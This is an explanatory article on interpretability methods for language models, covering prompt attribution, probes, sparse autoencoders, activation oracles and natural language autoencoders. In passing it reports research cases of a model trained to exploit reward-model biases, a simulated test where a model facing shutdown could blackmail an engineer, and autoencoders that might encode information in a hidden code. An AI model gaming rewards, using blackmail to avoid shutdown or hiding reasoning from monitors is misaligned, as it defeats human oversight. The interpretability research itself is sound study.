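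Suppose the person asking about loan interest adds three sentences to the question: (A) "I left school at fifteen", (B) "I have no qualifications because I dropped out early" and (C) "The loan is for a van". The question stays in every copy. The user runs each copy many times and counts the responses that leave out the interest rate, with these invented results:

| Sentences kept | Responses without the rate |
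|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| C only | 20% |
| A, B or both, without C | 70% |
| A, B or both, with C | 80% |

Removing A alone changes nothing, because B contains the same information, so A's leave-one-out score is 0. B's score is also 0, and C's is 10 points. The user would conclude that the van mattered and the schooling did not.

The Shapley scores correct this. A adds 60 points in the three of six possible orders where it comes before B, and nothing in the other three, where B is already there. A's score is the average, 30 points. B also scores 30, and C scores 10. The three scores add up to the 70-point difference between the complete input and the bare question.

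Even with a score of 30 for A, deleting A alone would leave the figure unchanged rather than lower it by 30 points. The figure would fall to 20% only if B were deleted too. A user should therefore try an edit before relying on it.

### Choosing the units

Scoring every word of a long document takes a lot of computation and produces results that are hard to read. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that scores paragraphs or sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. In one example, the question is where Beyoncé was born. The sentence containing "Born and raised in Houston" scores highest, so MExGen splits it and leaves the sentence about her career whole.

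The units in MExGen follow grammar, which may not match the distinctions a user cares about. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words themselves. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer does not eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the right two sentences, but the user wanted to know whether it mattered that tartare was the *only* dish. The user separated out "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", and both received high scores.

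CafGa also checks an explanation by removing the highest-scoring pieces first and tracking how quickly the answer changes. The resulting fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 with the new groups. Smaller pieces have an advantage on this measure because removing them takes out fewer irrelevant words along with the relevant ones. The pieces' scores show that both phrases affected the answer, but not how the model combined them, so they don't establish Boyle and colleagues' conclusion that the model reasoned correctly.

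### Replacing the removed text

MExGen deletes a unit of the input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having another language model fill the gap with different words, but saw no measurable benefit.

Deleting words can leave a broken sentence, such as "intense pain in the" without "neck". *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier tool, LLM Analyzer, that uses a sentence's grammatical structure to decide which words must be deleted together. In a test on 5,000 sentences from five fields, on average 97.2% of the edited versions contained no new grammatical errors.

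LLM Analyzer can also replace a phrase instead of deleting it. One exam question describes a woman 22 weeks pregnant with a urinary infection, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose the drug nitrofurantoin. Deleting "at 22 weeks gestation" tests whether the stage of pregnancy affected the answer. Changing it to 38 weeks, when Cheng and colleagues consider the drug unsuitable, tests whether the model used that information correctly. With this change, GPT-3.5 usually recommended something else but sometimes still chose nitrofurantoin.

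No replacement for a missing unit is neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two common definitions of a missing unit. One fills the gap without regard to the rest of the input, and the other fills it with something that fits the rest. In the loan example, a filler that fits sentence B would probably repeat that the user left school early, so the model would never see an input without that information. The two definitions agree only when the units are statistically independent, which sentences in a coherent text rarely are.

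### Turning a free-text answer into a number

A classifier already outputs a number, but a chatbot outputs paragraphs. If the model's probabilities are available, Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the original answer and measure how likely the model would be to generate it from the edited input. For an answer of ℓ tokens, the score is the average log probability per token:

v = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(token t | earlier answer tokens, edited input).

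When only text is available, the model writes a new answer, and the score is that answer's similarity to the original. In the Beyoncé example, an unchanged answer scores 1.0, "She was born in Houston" scores 0.4, and "Not in the context" scores 0.01.

How we measure an input's effect on the output considerably changes the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the parts of news articles by their effect on a model's summaries, using several text comparisons and a probability-based measure. Rankings based on different text comparisons correlated with each other at 0.68 to 0.95, but with the probability-based ranking at only 0.43 to 0.58.

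With CafGa and LLM Analyzer, the user instead defines a yes-or-no test, such as whether the answer contains "no". Because a chatbot's answer can vary from run to run, CafGa generates ten responses to each edited input and uses the share that pass. A yes-or-no test suits a user with a specific complaint. "Does the response give the interest rate?" checks only for that omission, whereas a measure of overall similarity would also reflect changes in tone and length. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are much harder to define for creative writing or complex reasoning.

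Some methods also assign importance scores to words the model has already generated. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against reading those scores as measures of the prompt's influence, an error it calls the self-attribution fallacy. If a model writes "born and raised in Houston", the word "Houston" may depend heavily on "born", but that does not tell the user which part of the prompt led the model to write "born".

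### Cost, and models that return only text

Leave-one-out needs one model run per unit, plus one on the original input. Exact Shapley scores need a run for every combination of units, or 8 runs for three sentences and 32,768 for fifteen. In practice, researchers estimate the scores from a sample of combinations. One of MExGen's variants uses about five to ten edited inputs per unit, removes no more than three units at a time, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores.

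Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods by removing the text each ranked highest, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen's variants beat PartitionSHAP, an existing Shapley-based tool, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Plain leave-one-out did nearly as well as the more elaborate variants, so it is a reasonable first choice when the input contains little repetition.

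They also asked the models to rank the units. For DeepSeek-V3's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the best MExGen variant scored 14.1 and the model's own ranking scored 13.5. The gap was much wider for the small model Granite-3.3, where the scores were 17.4 and 7.1 respectively when they used its probabilities. Newer models may rank their inputs better than either of these models.

Companies often provide a chatbot's text without its probabilities, and every run costs money. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) saves runs by keeping the chatbot's original answer and having a small open model estimate how likely that answer is after each edit to the input. The scores therefore reflect which parts of the input the small model is sensitive to, and these may differ from the parts that influenced the chatbot.

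In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) collect prompts and responses from a closed model and train a small network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. Training takes about 20,000 queries to the closed model, and later explanations take none. Their version of LIME, a standard perturbation method, needs about 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

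The researchers tested the method on biographies written from lists of facts. They gave the model only the selected facts, then only the remaining ones, and compared how well each new biography supported the original sentence. A larger gap means a better selection.

| Method | Gap for Llama-3.1-8B | Gap for Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Trained networks | 0.108 | 0.228 |
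| The model's own selection | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between facts and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The trained networks do nearly as well as LIME with a fraction of the computation, though for Gemma, asking the model directly worked better. The networks learn which sentences usually go together and don't rerun the model on the prompt being explained, so they could miss an unusual influence. Rezaee and colleagues also had to train them separately for each kind of task.

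### What the user studies measured

| Study | Participants and task | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (LLM Analyzer) | 8 people with experience of language models explained one GPT-3.5 answer and looked for edits that would change or preserve it | All finished; they rated the tool's helpfulness 4.12 out of 5 | Self-rated understanding |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues (MExGen) | 88 machine learning practitioners compared highlighted news articles | 64% preferred text-similarity scores, 31% preferred probability-based scores | Preference and perceived faithfulness |
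| Boyle and colleagues (CafGa), first stage | 6 people with machine learning experience and 4 novices built explanations for five tasks | Novices rated its help in understanding the model 6.3 out of 7, the others 5.8 | Self-rated understanding |
| Boyle and colleagues (CafGa), second stage | 4 experts picked the most helpful of three explanations in each of ten sets | They chose the user-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen 28% and PartitionSHAP 8% | Preference |

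None of these studies measured whether people acted better, for example by scoring how well they predicted the response to a new prompt or repaired a faulty one. The LLM Analyzer study came closest, because participants tried out edits and saw the responses. One participant found that removing two seemingly irrelevant segments made GPT-3.5 answer wrongly, which a developer could have investigated. Participants found it easier to explore what-if questions (4.62 out of 5) than to say why the model had answered as it did (3.75), and some struggled to interpret the Shapley scores.

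The MExGen study also gives a reason not to choose a method by popularity. In the automated tests, the probability-based scores performed best across different ways of measuring the change in output, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend them where available, but the practitioners preferred the alternative by two to one. The practitioners also chose explanations at mixed levels of detail over sentence-level ones 56% of the time, but that difference could be chance.

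### How attributions mislead

Repeated information also causes trouble outside invented examples. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents that repeat facts, for instance by restating a figure from a chart in a sentence. In one set of test questions, 19.5% relied on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as evidence. They then gave four models six-page extracts containing such repeated facts. Of the answers that had been correct, 76% to 94% stayed correct when the researchers covered the marked passage, but only 20% to 53% did when they covered every copy they had found.

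For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering one passage would therefore have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the fact. The experiment used only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol.

Splitting the credit can also mislead, because each mention of a repeated fact gets a lower score. If seven sentences in the loan example mentioned the user's schooling, each would score less than 9 points, and the van would come first with 10. Yuan and colleagues observed something similar with ContextCite, a method that fits a linear model to randomly edited inputs. The marked passage had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact appeared once and 13.0 when the input also contained copies of it.

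The researchers' remedy is to find all the copies of a fact and remove them together. An automatic version achieved 78% of the effect of removing every copy they had identified. Removing the copies together shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among the sources of an AI search answer, gives more credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources. That may be fair to publishers, but a user who wants to remove an error needs to know about both sources.

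Unnatural inputs are harder to detect. A model may change its answer because an edited prompt reads strangely, and the scores will then overstate how much the missing words mattered in the original. This can happen even when the edited prompt is grammatical. The two irrelevant segments that threw off GPT-3.5 may have exposed a real weakness, or the shortened text may have read like a different question. Replacing a segment with a natural alternative would help show which explanation is right.

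Different methods also disagree about the same response. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. In Rezaee and colleagues' biography tests, the sentence that leave-one-out ranked highest was among the top choices of a method based on the model's attention weights only 13% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from flaws in the methods, since *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods can favour particular words or positions regardless of meaning.

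But methods can also give different results because they measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley do for the loan prompt. Sarpong and Commey argue that "which method is correct?" is then usually the wrong question, and that researchers should report what they removed, what they replaced it with and what they measured. A user can test whether the proposed edit changes the output by making it and running the model several times.

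### Acting on a correct result

A correct attribution identifies parts of the input that the user can change without access to the network. Someone who learns that both remarks about school trigger the simplified answer can delete or reword them. Someone using a chatbot that searches documents can remove an outdated page, along with any others that repeat its claim. AI agents can also plan and run such edits automatically. Developers with access to the network can apply the same arithmetic to internal features instead of sentences.

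*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough, on average, to stop a model from choosing a wrong token. The paper suggests using the scores to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. Avoiding one error does not guarantee a right answer, so the user still has to check the new response.

Sometimes users should distrust the model rather than edit the prompt. If a doctor finds that the stage of pregnancy barely affects a drug recommendation, she should not rely on that recommendation, even if it is well written. Outsiders can run the same checks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend that someone other than the developer choose the edits to the input, because a developer could pick ones that hide undesirable behaviour.

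Editing the input is less useful when the user needs to keep the passage that causes the problem. A person asking about a loan to return to education may have to mention leaving school at fifteen. They can add "include the interest rate and the total cost", but the model will still see that they left school early, so it may still simplify whatever they forget to ask for.

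## Describing what the model represents internally

Editing the prompt can show that the remark about leaving school triggers the simplified answer, but finding out what the model inferred from that remark requires interpreting its activations.

Describing what a model represents internally may matter more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than earlier Claude models.

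Developers have four main tools for interpreting activations. The newest is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In the table below, "target" means the model the developer wants to understand.

| Tool | Input | Output | What training rewards | What the builder needs |
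|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An activation | The probability of a label chosen in advance | Correct labels | The target's activations; labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | An activation | The strengths of a few features | Accurate reconstruction from few features | Many activations, without labels; another model to name the features |
| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | An answer in words | The known answer | Activations; questions with known answers; a language model to fine-tune |
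| NLA | An activation | A few short paragraphs | Descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation | Activations; the target's weights, to make two copies |

### Probes

A developer who already knows what to look for can start with a probe, the tool behind the chatbot dashboard that displayed estimates of the user's age and education. For a yes-or-no label such as "little education", a linear probe computes

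p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the activation, w is a learned list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The developer collects activations from conversations with known labels and sets y to 1 where the label applies and 0 where it does not. Training then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

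which is largest for confident mistakes. A finished probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per activation, so a company can afford to run it on every token.

A probe detects only the label its developer chose, so a probe for education would not reveal that the model also represents the user as a foreigner. A probe can also learn to detect something that merely correlates with its label. If the less educated users in the training conversations mostly asked about manual work, the probe might detect manual work instead of education. Even when a probe can recover a label from the activations, that information may not affect the model's answer. The dashboard's designers checked for this last problem by shifting the activations along the education direction and checking that the answers changed.

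### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. It relies on the idea that a model represents many more concepts than an activation has numbers, but uses only a few of them at a time. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers each, and an SAE for this model may have tens of thousands of features.

The SAE first computes the strength of each feature i:

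fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ).

It then adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, to approximate the activation:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalises active features, so most strengths end up at exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list of features and a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.

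For the loan question, the result might be (with invented numbers)

h ≈ b + 8.1 d(bank loans) + 5.2 d(leaving school) + 2.4 d(request for an explanation).

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only approximate a model's activations, and what they leave out can matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the activations at one layer with the best SAE reconstructions of the time. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

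The directions an SAE learns, called features, come without labels. To label a feature, developers usually collect the passages where it is strongest and ask another language model what those passages have in common. Lin and Chanin (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability website Neuronpedia, that the label depends on subjective choices, such as how to word the request and which data to show the labelling model.

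These labels are often too broad. If a feature's strongest passages mention schools, universities and dropping out, the labelling model may label it "education". A user who sees that label can't tell whether the chatbot has made a judgement about them or only recognised the topic. Sometimes no feature matches the concept that matters. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, then examined it with an SAE. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them.

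A label can also describe what activates a unit but leave out what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of the network's own units pushes the model toward the word "John" in both a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and an unrelated prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of the inputs that activate the unit doesn't mention "John".

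### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation in place of a word, followed by a question, and writes an answer. A developer can use it to ask something specific, such as "What does the model assume about this user?" The oracle is closely related to the explainers that Li and colleagues trained to describe features.

Training questions with known answers are hard to find. One solution is to put the answer into the conversation. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to include a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response, and then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The researchers take an activation from this conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user. They know the answer from the earlier instruction. Training makes the words of that answer more probable, given the activation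 and the question.

The oracle has to generalise from such artificial cases to questions whose answers nobody knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. The researchers used a single, narrow set of training questions, which probably made both problems worse.

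The question can also hint at an answer. If a developer asks "Does the model think this user has little education?", the oracle can answer "yes" because that sounds likely, whatever the activation contains. An open question hints at less, but the answer may then leave out the education estimate.

### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA needs no questions. It consists of two modified copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Each round of training has five steps:

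1. Run the target on some text and record an activation h from one network layer.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word and let it write a description z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which computes its own version of the activation, AR(z).
4. Measure the squared distance between the two.
5. Adjust both models to reduce it.

The quantity to minimise, averaged over many activations and descriptions, is

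L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns to predict h from the description by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs a different method because words are discrete, so gradients cannot pass back through its choice of words. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from its earlier way of writing.

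Untrained copies cannot do this. The verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 truncated snippets of text and ask what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cutoff. Claude is given the text but not the activations, so its answers are guesses. The researchers then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

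They measure progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would leave.

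L does not require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the warm start did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information did not depend on the exact wording or order.

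The descriptions also became more informative during training. In tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, later versions recovered that information more often, including user traits such as gender or occupation. For the loan chatbot, an NLA might therefore mention an uneducated user even if no one had trained a probe for education.

NLAs require a lot of computation, however. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Once trained, the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token conversation in full would take about five million tokens. A developer therefore has to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine.

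### The model that answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one of these conversations. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

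They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. An NLA that invented references to languages would not have produced this pattern.

The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some foreign-language conversations in the training data into English and left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples that matched.

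In this case, developers took a specific action based on the representation-level explanation. They learned from the descriptions what kind of error to look for, and found evidence in the data that didn't depend on the NLA. The most direct test of the cause would be to retrain the model without the faulty pairs. A probe for "the user speaks Russian" could have detected the same belief, but nobody had a reason to build one.

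### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

A developer can also test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, Δ, is a direction from rabbit toward mouse. They added it to the target's activation at the line break:

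h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation's length. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some verses were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may have been spread over several tokens or stored mainly at another layer, or the reconstruction may have been too imprecise.

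Even a clean success might not have shown that the plan had changed, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and Δ might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt that contained a line of code rewarding even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting direction produced odd numbers more often than a random direction did. The edit did not name the desired answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

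### Invented details and missing concepts

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For Opus 4.6, the input supported 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims that named a person, work or other entity and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

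A developer can check claims about the input against the text, but not claims about what the model inferred from it. The verbalizer is itself a language model and could make inferences that the target never made. Given an activation that encodes "loan" and "left school", it might write that the user has little education, even if the target represented only those two facts. Probes and SAEs apply much simpler calculations to the activation, so they are less able to add inferences.

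NLAs also miss things. In a simulated test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model learns compromising information about an engineer who plans to shut it down. The model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. An NLA's descriptions also depend on which network layer it is trained on. For the model that exploited its scoring system, an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned those biases as a known phenomenon, while one trained two-thirds of the way through named only individual biases.

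### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the description is right, even though the reconstructor receives only the description. The reconstructor just needs the wording to vary consistently with the activations. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs and "dog" for every activation about cats. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to map "cat" to dog activations and vice versa, and the error would be the same as if the labels were correct.

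The same reasoning applies to any reversible change. Let π be a rule that turns each description into a different one, and let π⁻¹ undo it. If the verbalizer writes π(z) in place of z, and the reconstructor applies π⁻¹ before it does anything else, then

AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z).

The loss L is the same for both pairs of models. Paraphrasing or translating the descriptions would not reveal the swap either, because a false description such as "cat" is still false when reworded or translated.

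In August 2026, researchers showed that something similar can happen in practice. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, using Anthropic's published code. For one NLA, they changed the warm start by asking Claude to write false statements related to each text. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the NLA's statements were plausible, meaning true of the text.

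| Stage | Normal warm start: FVE | Normal warm start: plausible | False warm start: FVE | False warm start: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the warm start | 0.61 | 21% | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 7.6% | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but made its statements less accurate.

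One likely reason is that the reconstructor gets most of the information it needs from a small part of the description. Claude nearly always quoted the last few letters or words of the text correctly, even when the researchers asked it for falsehoods. When they trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of a description can therefore be wrong without lowering the FVE much. The false statements may also have varied with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor learned to use, as in the cats and dogs example.

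Reinforcement learning can remove text introduced in the warm start. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps, because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. Training seems to remove useless text more reliably than false text.

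The exact percentages probably do not apply to larger models. The researchers used a fifth of the data that Anthropic had used for the same model, and even their normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. However, the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, about 0.61, so in this comparison too, a better reconstruction score did not go with more accurate descriptions.

Another weakness of the squared error is that it weights each part of an activation by its size. An estimate of the user's education might account for 1% of the variance and still determine how the chatbot explains a loan, yet an NLA could leave it out while barely increasing its error. SAEs share this problem because they are also trained to reconstruct activations. Comparisons with SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, suggest that the usual summary scores often don't show whether an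 SAE has found the more complex features a network has learned.

A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the reconstruction, such as the faulty training data in the Russian case or a change in behaviour after an edit.

### Reading neurons directly

All four tools require extra training, and the case for SAEs in particular depends on the assumption that the network's own units are unreadable. Each of these units, called neurons, computes one number, multiplies it by a fixed pattern and adds the result to the activation passing through the network. Researchers had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

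In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early examples of superposition and now thinks he and his colleagues misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he concluded that the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

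Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative outputs count separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the change to better tools and newer models. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

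Cammarata calls the 90% figure preliminary. It depends on how strong an output has to be to count and on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final list of passages might count two jobs where someone who had watched the neuron develop would see one that grew.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to write descriptions of the model's neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even an imprecise description of a neuron for Colorado would rule out a recipe. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

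Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron shows how this fits with the older findings, because it adds the same word for a password cracker and a Gospel, two inputs with little in common.

The two sides may partly be describing different things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks pack concepts together in the activations passed between layers, but not in the neurons. If so, developers could read the neurons directly but would still need an SAE or an NLA for those activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computation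 as sparsely as SAE features do.

Critics question how much the new results show. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Even if each neuron were readable, the explanation might not be, because so many neurons contribute to each token. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the outputs they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read a list that long,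 so a developer still has to select the few neurons that matter for a particular question.

Neurons are an easy place to start because using them requires no training or labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with labelled examples is probably better off using a probe.

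### Tools for open and closed models

Anyone with the necessary hardware can download an open-weight model, record its activations and train any of these tools, and for some models other people have already done the training. Lin and Chanin report that, as of May 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia could use NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B in a browser. Researchers could also use their own programs to submit up to 120 requests of up to 16 tokens each per hour, for a total of 1,920 tokens, or a few pages of conversation.

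The site also has labelled SAEs for models including Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Lin and Chanin tried passing SAE features to an NLA's verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, though they do not know why this works. Developers who have fine-tuned an open model may be able to reuse an existing NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they did not study this carefully.

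Another option is the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given point, even if they never appear in the response. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* and have released code, ready-made lenses and a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens is a single linear calculation at each network layer, so it takes much less compute to run than an NLA, but it produces a list of words, which is harder to interpret than a paragraph.

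All of these tools need activations, so outsiders cannot apply them to a closed model that returns only text. Anthropic uses NLAs on Claude before release, but the trained NLAs it has published are for open models (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). It's also unclear how well the recent findings about neurons apply to closed models, whose designs are secret (testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026).

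Users of a closed chatbot can still ask it for its reasons and edit their prompts. They could also run the same conversation through an open model and read that model's activations, but the results would describe only the open model. If Gemma inferred that the person asking about the loan had little education, the closed chatbot might have simplified its answer because it inferred that the person was a teenager.

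## Linking the levels into one explanation

Suppose three features are active while the chatbot answers the loan question: "bank loans", "user has little education" and "simple vocabulary". This list does not show whether the education feature strengthened the vocabulary feature, or whether both responded separately to the remark about leaving school. A developer needs to know which, because weakening the education feature will improve the answer only if that feature affects the choice of words.

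### Circuits and attribution graphs

To find such links, researchers treat the network as a graph. Each node is a part of the network, and an edge joins two nodes when one's output feeds into the other. A circuit is a small set of nodes and edges that can do a particular task nearly as well as the whole network. The nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons. A circuit of this kind shows where information flows but not what it means, because a block of thousands of neurons has no simple label.

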